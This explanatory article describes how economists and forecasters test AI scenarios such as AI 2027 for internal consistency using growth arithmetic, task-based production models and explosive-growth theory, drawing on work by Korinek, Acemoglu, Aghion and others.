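# Testing AI scenarios with growth and compute models

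## What does it mean to test an AI scenario with a model?

Narrative scenarios are dated stories of how artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects might unfold, with specific events and often numbers. Research groups, governments and investors write them to think through a technology whose course nobody can forecast with confidence. The numbers make the stories checkable. For example, the share of work that machines take over limits how fast output can grow, and speeding up AI research by a certain factor requires enough chips and ideas. Economists and AI forecasters have built mathematical models of these links. Testing a scenario with a model is a consistency check on whether the scenario's claims can all be true together, given the model and the evidence on the model's inputs.

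*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read scenario, illustrates the kinds of claims there are to check. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems speed up its own research. In early 2026, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress, meaning progress in the methods for building AI, 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI help. This multiple reaches 4 by March 2027, when AI has taken over the coding, and 50 by September 2027. At the end of 2028, AI-directed factories produce a million new robots a month, and this robot economy, on its own, would double in about a year. In a co-author's summary, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI automates most of the economy by about 2029.

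Some of these figures constrain one another. Kokotajlo and colleagues hold that about half of past AI progress came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, so making algorithmic progress four times as fast only roughly doubles the overall pace (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5). Anyone who accepts the fourfold figure and the even split must also accept the smaller total. Models let us trace such implications through more claims and longer chains of reasoning.

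### Consistent, likely, useful

People who argue about a scenario often confuse three questions: whether its claims can all be true together, whether they are likely, and whether the story is useful. The answer to one can be yes while the answer to another is no.

Consistency is a property of the claims taken as a set. Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, proposes judging a scenario's quality by its consistency and its traceability, which is roughly how well a reader can follow how the writers reached their claims. A consistent story can still be very improbable, and adding detail makes it more so. If ten independent claims each have an 80 percent chance of coming true, the chance that all of them do is about 11 percent. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, accepts this trade-off in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He says that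 vague statements are more often right, but specific ones give people something to work with. He recalls giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the particular goals that the story assigns to its AI systems.

Lifland also points to the opposite mistake. A scenario can be too calm to be likely if its writer always picks the likeliest next step. Suppose that some drastic event has a 3 percent chance of happening in any month. The writer will leave it out every time, yet the chance of at least one such event over three years is two in three. Dates need similar care. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues treated 2027 as the single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, but they added a note in November 2025 that their median dates were somewhat later, so they gave better than even odds to a later arrival.

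A scenario's usefulness depends on its purpose. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that defence planners prepare for contingencies that are plausible, consequential and hard to handle, without first agreeing on how probable they are. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* offers "internally coherent, contrasting futures" for trying out policies. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is mainly a recommendation, though its writers do call the effects that follow from their plan predictions. Planners have long disagreed over whether to judge scenarios by plausibility or by probability. Ramírez and Selin (2014) argue in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* that they don't have to choose, because both are useful. Either way, the scenario should first be checked for consistency, because a story that contradicts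 itself has no probability to estimate and describes no possible future to plan for.

### The arithmetic of growth

The simplest check is to convert between levels, annual growth rates and doubling times, which doesn't require a model. An economy that grows at an annual rate g for n years ends up (1 + g)^n times its starting size. If it becomes M times larger in n years, its average annual growth rate is M^(1/n) − 1. The doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), or roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate when growth is slow.

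| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 10 years | Size after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 4.6 times | 10 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 times | 51 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times | 32,768 times |

Intuitions about growth rates are unreliable, so the economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, advise first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years and then working out the annual rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time sounds like a great deal, but it takes growth of 4.7 percent a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that pace would make people a hundred times as rich. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* estimates that output per person in the leading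 economies has grown about 2 percent a year since 1900. At that rate, a tenfold rise takes 116 years. Growth of 30 percent a year, the usual threshold for "explosive growth", multiplies output by 13.8 in a decade, while doubling every year multiplies it by 1,024. The AI Futures Project depicts world output growing roughly 200-fold in the 2030s, which is about 70 percent a year.

A scenario contradicts itself if output grows 30 percent a year for a decade and the economy ends up five times larger. Ten years of growth at 30 percent would make the economy 13.8 times larger, and it would pass the fivefold mark soon after the sixth year. Growing fivefold in ten years takes 17.5 percent a year. The contradiction is arithmetic, so the writer has to change one of the numbers, whatever theory of AI the scenario uses.

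The story's figures can be reconciled if the writer meant a peak growth rate rather than an average. If growth climbs in even steps from 2 percent in the first year to 30 percent in the tenth, the economy ends up 4.3 times larger, close to the story's figure. So for any growth rate, we first need to establish which years it covers and what it is being compared with. For example, Goldman Sachs estimates that widespread AI adoption would make GDP 7 percent higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been, which adds only about 0.7 percentage points to growth each year.

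National accounts allow another check of this kind. Gross domestic product (GDP) equals, by definition, the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports, and every dollar of it is somebody's income. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay published in February 2026, is written as a memo from June 2028. Brady (2026) describes its premise as AI that proves "fantastic for profits and disastrous for demand". The scenario includes "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. The economics newsletter Economic Forces objected in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026) that GDP cannot rise while every component of spending falls. Fortune (2026) reports a similar objection from the investment firm Citadel.

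The identity rules out that combination and very little else. If consumption is 70 out of a GDP of 100 and falls by a tenth, the other 30 must grow by more than 23 percent for GDP to rise. That is a lot, but it isn't a contradiction, and Economic Forces itself points to the hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centres. Whether firms would keep investing while their customers cut back depends on behaviour, so answering that takes a model. The essay opens by saying it is "a scenario, not a prediction", which is a fair reply to the objection that its story is unlikely but not to the objection that the story contradicts itself.

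### Terms and models

Most claims in a scenario are in different units. Getting from "AI performs 30 percent of tasks" to "output grows 15 percent a year" requires a production function, a formula that gives output from inputs such as labour, machines and technology. One of its parameters, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input or task can replace another. Suppose an economy consists of two tasks of equal weight, and AI makes one of them ten times as abundant while the other stays the same. Output rises 5.5-fold if the tasks are perfect substitutes, and 3.2-fold if the elasticity is one. Below one, the scarce task limits total output. At 0.5, output rises 1.8-fold, and even an unlimited supply of the automated task could not quite double it.

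Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Suppose output grows 3 percent in a year, labour 1 percent and capital 2 percent, and workers receive 60 percent of income. Labour then contributes 0.6 points of output growth and capital 0.8, and the remaining 1.6 points are TFP growth. Scenario writers who attribute a boom to "better technology" are making a claim about TFP growth.

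Effective compute is the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data. For example, four times the computing power with methods three times as efficient gives twelve times the effective compute. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. In *AI 2027*, it lasts about a year.

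Three families of model connect these quantities. Economic growth models start from some amount of automation and derive output, wages and growth. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews these models. Compute-based models project AI progress from trends in chips, investment and the computing power used in training. Integrated models, such as *GATE* (2025) from the research organisation Epoch AI, combine the two approaches, so that AI progress, investment and the wider economy determine one another. None of the families has a long track record. Sarma and colleagues find that the field lacks independent validation of its influential models, and they call for the kind of adversarial scrutiny that climate models receive.

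### The procedure, step by step

A consistency check starts with a list of the scenario's numerical claims. Compiling it takes judgment, because scenarios are often worded tentatively and a model needs a number for every year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for instance, writes in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". To model this claim, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) assumes that world GDP grows at its historical 2.07 percent until the end of 2026, then at 15 percent in 2027 and 30 percent a year from 2028. Much of that path is the modellers' own interpretation, so if it failed a check, Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that he had not predicted 30 percent growth from 2028.

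The next step is to choose a model that links the claims on the list, and to check what it leaves out. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a task-based model of the US economy up to 2030, in which people or machines perform each of many tasks. The model covers output, wages, unemployment and labour's share of income. It does not include advances in robotics or a slump in which job losses depress spending, so it cannot test a scenario that depends on either.

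The next step is to search for parameter values that reproduce the scenario's claims. Suppose a scenario has US growth reaching 15 percent a year by 2030. The model of Korinek and colleagues produces that growth in their "extreme" case, where AI can affect half of all tasks, measured by their weight in the economy. People use AI in 60 percent of the instances of those tasks, such as reviewing one contract or taking one patient's history, and each of those instances becomes about 2.2 times as productive. AI then takes part in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent of all task instances. The two shares enter the model only as a product, so 60 percent of tasks with 50 percent use would give the same result. Such a search usually finds more than one combination of values, and the check has to consider all of them.

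When a model has many parameters, modellers can run it thousands of times with randomly drawn values to see which parameters most affect the result. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* did this to compare an "Agent World" with a "Tool World". Growth was 3.8 percentage points a year higher in the Agent World on average, but only 2.6 points higher in the median run, which suggests that some very large results pull up the mean. The rate at which computing power converts into AI agents was one of the influential parameters, so anyone who doubts the result could look for evidence about that rate.

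The last step is to compare the values with that evidence. Korinek and colleagues make this easy, since their table of parameters gives sources for some numbers and marks the rest as "scenario assumptions". For mid-2026, they put the share of tasks affected by AI at 14 percent, based on observed use, and the use of AI within those tasks at 10 percent, based on surveys of firms. Together, these mean that AI is used in 1.4 percent of all task instances. The extreme case requires 30 percent by the start of 2030, with 60 percent use in half of all tasks. That is a 21-fold rise in three and a half years, or a 2.4-fold rise each year. Half of all tasks is near the high end of what researchers have rated as feasible for AI, while the 60 percent use and the growth in the gain per instance are assumptions. The comparison tests the scenario only where the evidence comes from outside it, because a value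 taken from the scenario will necessarily agree with it.

### Three verdicts

If no parameter values reproduce the claims, the scenario is inconsistent, at least within that model. Some inconsistencies, such as the clash between 30 percent growth and a fivefold economy, are arithmetic and hold in every model, but others may result from the model's limitations. For example, no setting of the model by Korinek and colleagues would reproduce the spiral of layoffs and falling demand in Citrini's memo, because they left that feedback out. They also note that their model cannot produce the explosive, research-driven acceleration that other growth models allow. Before calling a scenario impossible, a fair tester would try a model that contains the mechanism it depends on.

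A scenario may instead work only with values outside the evidence, which makes it strained. In the extreme case, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. If a writer wanted the same gain from an AI that affects only 20 percent of tasks, then to a first approximation each instance of those tasks would have to become 3.3 times as productive, even if people used AI in every instance. The gains that Korinek and colleagues assume for mid-2026, based on trials and experience at the frontier, range from 1.35 to 1.57 times. A strained scenario can still come true, since AI may do things that nobody has yet measured. But its writers have to justify one identifiable number, and arguing about that number is better than arguing about whether the story "feels" realistic. The line between strained scenarios and others is not sharp. The extreme case's factor of 2.2 also exceeds current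 measurements, and how strained it looks depends on how fast one expects the gains to grow.

A scenario is consistent if the model reproduces its claims with parameter values that fall within the evidence. Consistency is much weaker than support for the scenario, because evidence on these parameters is thin and the ranges are wide, so scenarios that exclude one another can all pass. For example, Korinek and colleagues use a single model to produce three scenarios, in which GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent above its path without AI. They attach no probability to any of the three, and at most one can be right.

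The required values also have to occur together. Moll and Imas show that a textbook growth model with innocuous-looking parameters can produce an AI-driven growth explosion, which they take as proof that double-digit growth is possible in theory. They still think it extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, because it requires five groups of assumptions to all hold, including fast automation across the whole economy and continued high spending on whatever gets automated. If each group had a 70 percent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about 17 percent. They are probably not independent, and the true probability could be much higher or lower, but a consistency check can't determine it.

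The default settings of Epoch AI's GATE model include Epoch AI's own estimate of how strongly tasks hold one another back. With these settings, the model gives growth of 23 percent in 2027, but Epoch AI considers it "extremely unlikely" that this figure will turn out to be correct.

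## How much output follows from a given amount of automation?

The effect of automation on output depends on both how much work AI takes over and how much cheaper that work becomes. Scenario writers often state only the amount of work and leave the reader to assume that output rises to match. But a machine that does a job at the same cost as a person makes nobody richer. In the accounting of automation by the economists Jones and Tonetti, firms switch a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines improve much faster than people do.

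Under Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, a small fall in the cost of one activity raises total factor productivity (TFP) by the percentage fall times the activity's share of total spending. Suppose an economy spends $2 of every $100 on reviewing contracts, and AI makes the reviews 30 percent cheaper. The economy saves 60 cents in every $100, so TFP rises by about 0.6 percent. The theorem holds for almost any production function in an efficient economy, provided the change is small. The total TFP gain is the sum of the savings over all the tasks that AI affects.

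### Four numbers multiplied

For AI, economists usually write the sum as a product:

TFP gain ≈ share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × cost saving × labour's share of value

The formula includes labour's share because the savings are on labour, which accounts for only part of the value of an economy's output. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) calculates 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, a total gain of 0.66 percent over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula with their own readings of the evidence and get 6.8 percent. The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, lists both sets of inputs beside those of Korinek and colleagues, whose three scenarios run from 2024 to 2030.

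| | Tasks exposed | Worth automating, or done with AI | Cost saving | Labour's share | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in 10 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 (log) | 60% | 0.7% in 6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 (log) | 60% | 3.2% in 6 years |
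| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 (log) | 60% | 14.4% in 6 years |

Aghion and Bunel's result is ten times Acemoglu's because their exposed share is three times as high, their share worth automating 2.2 times and their cost saving 1.5 times, and the formula multiplies these inputs together. Small disagreements about each input therefore produce a large disagreement about the effect on the economy, and the formula can't be used to determine which inputs are right.

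Acemoglu's 20 percent for exposure matches a study that rated individual tasks, while Aghion and Bunel prefer one that rated the abilities jobs require, which classes about 60 percent of US work as exposed to AI. That study did not weight tasks by their share of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel have to assume that weighting would make little difference. The 23 percent is the share of vision tasks in which AI would pay for itself at current costs, according to research on computer vision. Aghion and Bunel object that keeping this figure for a decade assumes AI gets no cheaper. If computing costs keep falling 22 percent a year, the share reaches about 50 percent within ten years. For the cost saving, Acemoglu averages two trials and leaves out a third, in which programmers gained 56 percent, because its task was too narrow, but Aghion and Bunel include it.

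Aghion and Bunel's objection about falling costs is strong. The 60 percent figure for exposure is weaker, because it is based on the abilities used in whole jobs rather than on spending. They estimate that AI would add 0.07 percentage points to annual growth with the lowest defensible inputs and 1.24 with the highest, with a central figure of 0.68. As a cross-check, they calculate that AI would add 1.3 points a year if it matched electricity in 1920s Europe and 0.8 if it matched the US digital boom.

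The cost savings in the table also use different units, and Korinek and colleagues measure theirs in logarithms. A saving of 0.30 means that costs fall 26 percent and productivity rises 35 percent, so the choice of unit matters little. At 0.80, however, costs fall 55 percent and productivity rises 123 percent. Using 55 or 123 percent in the formula instead of 0.80 would give a TFP gain of 10 or 22 percent, respectively, rather than 14.

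### From productivity to output

The product gives TFP, but scenarios usually give GDP. Korinek and colleagues use a fuller model of the US economy to get from TFP to GDP in four steps.

In the model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If AI makes a task 10 percent cheaper relative to the rest, the economy uses only about 5 percent more of it, so spending shifts towards the tasks that AI has not improved. Further savings on the cheaper tasks then raise TFP by less, which is why the full model's TFP gain in the extreme case is 13.4 percent, slightly below the simple product. The value of 0.5 comes originally from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and other estimates exceed one.

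Firms assign each task to people or capital, whichever is cheaper. AI can help a worker do a task or do it alone. When AI does a task alone, all the money that went to wages for that task goes to the owners of capital, even if AI is only slightly cheaper. AI works alone in 50 percent of its uses in the modest scenario, 75 percent in the substantial scenario and 90 percent in the extreme scenario. One new task for people appears for every two tasks automated in the modest scenario and for every four in the substantial scenario. No new tasks for people appear in the extreme scenario.

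Automation makes capital scarcer, so its rental price rises and investors supply more. The model assumes that investors supply 3 percent more capital when the rental price rises by 1 percent.

In the model, AI affects only "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of US workers. Wages in these occupations fall each year by half the gap to the market-clearing level. That is too slow to keep everyone employed, so firms lay people off. Laid-off workers then have to look for jobs, and searching for other kinds of work is only 17 percent as effective as searching within their old field. The figure drops to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one.

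| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP above the no-AI path | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP above the no-AI path | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Capital stock above the no-AI path | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
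| Average wage against the no-AI path | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage against the no-AI path | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages against the no-AI path | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive unemployment (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, and nearly all the gain goes to owners of capital. The more slowly wages adjust, the more cognitive workers lose through unemployment rather than lower pay. With fully flexible wages, cognitive pay falls 42 percent below its no-AI path and overall unemployment is only 3.1 percent. With very rigid wages, cognitive pay ends up slightly above that path, but unemployment reaches 15 percent. GDP varies much less, ending 37 percent above its no-AI path with flexible wages and 29 percent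 above it with rigid ones, so readers can infer little about who loses from a scenario's growth rate.

### Why 13 percent more productivity gives 32 percent more output

TFP leaves out the contribution of additional capital, and the extreme scenario adds a lot of capital. Growth accounting measures each contribution to output in log points, which can be summed. The TFP gain adds 13 points. Capital rises by 45 points and earns an average of about 47 percent of income over the period, which adds 21 points. Employment falls by 9 points with an average income share of 53 percent, which reduces output by 5 points. The total of roughly 29 points is close to the model's output gain of 28 points, or 32 percent.

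Most of the extra output therefore comes from capital, so the assumption about its supply matters. Korinek and colleagues vary that assumption while keeping automation the same. When they reduce the supply response from 3 percent to 1 percent, the extreme scenario's GDP gain shrinks to 21 percent and the average wage falls 9 percent below its no-AI path. With unlimited capital at an unchanged price, the gains are 43 percent for GDP and 30 percent for the average wage.

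The model's own figures suggest that even the middle run would require a great deal of investment. Without AI, the capital stock would be worth 3.5 years of output, so 56 percent more capital is worth almost two years of output. At the GDP levels in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the interactive version of the model, that is about $66 trillion. Nearly all of it would have to be added between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, which would take roughly half of everything the United States produced in that period, on top of ordinary investment. Korinek and colleagues don't model saving, and they allow for foreign finance. They acknowledge that their supply response is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, but argue that AI computing capacity draws on world capital markets and takes only a year or two to build. That argument is stronger for data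 centres than for an economy-wide expansion of this size. A writer who uses the 32 percent figure should be ready to explain how the extra capital would be financed.

### Why faster innovation adds so little

Korinek and colleagues call it surprising that faster innovation hardly matters in their results. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI.

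Several features of the model produce this result. Research spending is a fixed share of GDP on any given date, so a 32 percent larger economy spends 32 percent more on research. That raises the growth rate of ideas from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year, but the extra growth has little time to accumulate by 2030. New ideas also get harder to find as the stock of ideas grows, so even permanently higher spending would make the stock only about 10 percent larger, and that would take decades. Physical tasks, such as running experiments, also limit research.

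New ideas also don't lead to better AI in the model. Research makes people more productive at everything they do, but it doesn't automate anything. Any gains from AI improving itself are already included in the assumed productivity gain per task. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require such self-improvement, so the process that matters most to stories like *AI 2027* is an input to the model. The small innovation effect is therefore not evidence against those stories. Korinek and colleagues call it a likely lower bound, and more than one economist who reviewed their draft thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

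### What the model leaves out

The model omits robots and demand effects, and these omissions bias its results in opposite directions. Robots that could do physical work would raise output, and Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 mainly because the model leaves them out. Weak demand would lower output, but the model computes GDP from supply alone, as Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out. Ignoring demand matters little when unemployment is 3.9 percent, but a lot when it is 11.9 percent. The model also excludes financial crises, policy responses and the boost to demand from building data centres.

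Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to their scenarios. Their reviewers disagreed about the range. Some regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one was too low given the data so far. The team surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI's abilities and use, then ran the model on the responses of the 3,259 who answered every question. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6 percent, with the middle half of respondents between 3 and 19 percent. Respondents did not forecast GDP themselves, so these figures are only what their beliefs about AI would imply if the model were right. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two will show how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity gains are rising.

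### Running the model backwards

The same equations can check whether a scenario's growth rate is consistent with its share of automated work. The table below shows results for two cases in which AI takes over some share of cognitive work by the start of 2030 and creates no new tasks for people. The first uses the extreme scenario's productivity gain and capital supply. The second gives an upper limit by assuming that AI's work costs nothing and capital is unlimited. Both make the optimistic assumption that displaced workers move to new occupations at once, which would raise the extreme scenario's GDP gain from 32 percent to about 43 percent.

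| Cognitive work automated by 2030 | GDP gain, extreme-scenario settings | Average growth from mid-2026 | GDP gain, ceiling | Average growth, ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 4% | 14% | 6% |
| 25% | 20% | 8% | 40% | 12% |
| 50% | 49% | 14% | 111% | 26% |
| 100% | 144% | 32% | 607% | 78% |

If AI does a share x of all work, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − x)^(1/(1 − σ)) times its no-AI level, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Half of cognitive work is 31 percent of all work, and with an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is 2, so automating that half could raise output to at most 1/0.69², or about 2.1 times its no-AI level. A story in which AI automates a quarter of cognitive work by 2030 and growth averages 20 percent a year exceeds the limit. Its writer could make it consistent by automating more work, adding robots or arguing for a higher elasticity. With an elasticity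 of 0.75, the exponent is 4, and automating half of cognitive work could multiply output by as much as 4.5. The limit therefore depends on the elasticity, and the evidence on its value is not very firm.

Growth that looks too low is harder to rule out. Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's reach and productivity gain with the extreme scenario's automation share. They also assume slow job search, no new tasks and scarce capital. GDP then rises 7.2 percent, while total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP. A story in which half of cognitive work is automated by 2030 but growth stays at 3 percent therefore requires tiny savings per task, a severe shortage of capital or mass unemployment. Tiny savings would give firms little reason to automate so much so quickly, so the writer has to say what is holding growth down.

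Korinek and colleagues use *AI 2027* as one of the benchmarks for their extreme scenario, though the two are only loosely similar. In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly half of cognitive work and no physical work by the start of 2030, whereas in *AI 2027* it has by then automated most of the economy, including factories. The model can be used to check what *AI 2027* describes for cognitive work, but not for physical work, and not whether growth would last beyond 2030. Aghion and Bunel expect the boost from automating goods and services to end once the whole economy has adopted AI, so lasting rapid growth would need a further source, such as the automation of physical work or of research.

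## When do growth models allow double-digit growth?

Standard growth models can produce double-digit growth in two ways. Machines can take over so much of the work that building more machines no longer requires more workers, or AI can speed up the discovery of new ideas. Economists largely agree on the algebra of both. They disagree mainly about how long some work will still need people, and how much that work will hold back the rest.

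### Machines that build machines

In today's economy, adding machines without adding workers soon brings diminishing returns. A builder with one driver gains little from a second excavator. Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are accordingly below one. Trammell and Korinek show that growth changes character if AI raises this elasticity above one, because capital can then drive growth on its own. When machines can do all the work, the capital stock K changes each year by

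sAK − dK

where s is the share of output that people invest, A is the yearly output of each unit of capital, and d is the share of capital that wears out. Dividing by K gives a growth rate of sA − d. With rough present-day values, that is 0.25 × 0.33 − 0.05, or about 3 percent. Full automation would therefore leave growth close to where it is now if nothing else changed.

| Share of output invested | Yearly output per unit of capital | Growth, with 5% wear |
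|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 3% |
| 0.45 | 0.33 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 10% |
| 1.00 | 0.33 | 28% |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 30% |

Saving alone can't produce explosive growth at today's output per unit of capital (A), since even an economy that consumed nothing would grow by less than 30 percent a year. Machines would also have to produce output worth their cost in less time. If they keep improving, so that A rises every year, growth accelerates. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses input-output tables to estimate that a fully automated economy could double in about a year without further technological improvement.

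Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, get 30 percent growth from cheap digital workers. In their model, people invest both in ordinary capital and in AI systems that each do one person's work, and technology does not improve. Growth passes 30 percent if a digital worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the savings rate. They estimate the cost at about $15,000, based on the human brain's estimated computing power and the price of computing, and at that cost a savings rate of 20 percent is enough. The result is sensitive to this estimate, since the economy would have to invest 46 percent of its output at $50,000 per worker and all of it at $150,000. The $15,000 covers only computing and electricity, so it suits office work much better than work that needs a robot body.

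Nobody knows how saving would respond. Trammell and Korinek note that automation moves income towards owners of capital, who tend to save more than wage earners, but that saving could fall if retirees own most of the capital. They also show that, under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop an acceleration driven by ever-better machines. If machines do not keep improving, the outcome can depend on saving. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) describes a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania in which the gap between those two growth rates is due to how saving responds.

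Land and other natural resources would slow a machine economy but could still allow double-digit growth, because their share of income is small. Trammell and Korinek put it below 5 percent. In the version of the model they prefer, long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by the income share of the inputs that cannot be accumulated. Those inputs are now labour and land, which receive about 67 percent of income, so technology growth of 1 percent a year gives 1.5 percent growth. If land were the only such input and received 5 percent of income, the same technology growth would give 20 percent growth. A resource that nothing could replace would eventually stop growth altogether, though Trammell and Korinek think such a limit is a long way off.

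### AI that produces ideas

Economists describe research with an idea production function, which gives the growth rate of technology, T, from the amount of research, R:

growth rate of T = constant × R^λ / T^φ

The exponent λ is below one if researchers duplicate one another's work, and φ is above zero if ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Ideas do seem to get harder to find. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that inventors' share of the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 while productivity growth lagged.

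Suppose that output is T × K^β, where K stands for everything the economy can produce more of. An economy that is 1 percent larger can afford 1 percent more capital, which raises output by β percent. It can also afford 1 percent more research, which eventually raises technology by λ/φ percent. Growth accelerates if the two gains add up to more than the 1 percent that started the process:

β + λ/φ > 1

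Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be about 0.32 for the United States, so β has to exceed 0.68 for β + λ/φ to exceed 1. Today β is roughly capital's share of income, between a third and two fifths, and the sum is about 0.7. If AI could replace all labour, and land kept 5 percent of income, β would be 0.95 and the sum 1.27. The equations then give infinite output at a definite date. No economy can produce infinite output, so some limit that the equations leave out would have to slow growth before then.

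Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, which started much of the current debate, uses this reasoning to explain economic history. For most of the past 10,000 years, more output meant more food and therefore more people, so labour grew along with capital and technology, and growth sped up. In the late nineteenth century, richer families began to have fewer children, this link broke, and growth in the leading economies settled at a steady rate. AI that replaces workers would restore the link. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. They put the odds that both widespread automation and explosive growth happen by 2100 at about even. Their estimate is considerably bolder than Davidson's because it already accounts for the chance that such AI never arrives.

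The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, objected to the historical comparison. Growth has risen from almost nothing to about 3 percent a year. That is a thirtyfold increase if early growth was 0.1 percent and a hundredfold increase if it was 0.03 percent, so another tenfold increase, to 30 percent, looks unremarkable. But it would add about 27 percentage points, whereas the whole historical increase is only about three. In a debate published as Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu replied that farming and industry brought accelerations of roughly this order, and that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown at double-digit rates. Catch-up growth shows that an economy can build and reorganise at that pace, but those countries could copy existing technology, which the leading economies cannot do. The ratio argument also depends on ancient growth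 rates that nobody knows well, so industrial-era data deserve more weight than the long historical curve.

Trammell and Korinek find that automating production is the more reliable route to fast growth. Automating research alone may speed up growth if many AI researchers can usefully work in parallel, but growth may remain bounded if research has other bottlenecks, such as experiments that take a fixed time.

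### Tasks that stay unautomated

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that essential tasks which are hard to improve can hold back growth even when automation is nearly complete. The formula used above to check growth rates against automated work gives this limit. If AI makes a share a of equally important tasks free, workers can move to the rest and the elasticity σ is below one, output rises at most to

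(1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times its old level. Part of the gain comes from workers who leave the automated tasks, because each remaining task then gets 1/(1 − a) times as much labour. The rest comes from replacing some of the scarce tasks with free ones. When half of all tasks become free, moving the workers doubles output. If tasks combine in fixed proportions (σ = 0), there is nothing more to gain. At σ = 0.5, substitution doubles output again, for a fourfold rise.

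| Share of tasks made free | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |

The formula gives a maximum size for the economy, and the growth rate depends on how quickly the economy approaches it. With σ = 0.3, freeing 90 percent of tasks allows average growth of up to 18 percent a year if it takes 20 years, and up to 7 percent if it takes 50. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* makes the same point with simulations in which double-digit growth lasts for years or decades while automation spreads, then fades as the remaining tasks come to dominate the economy.

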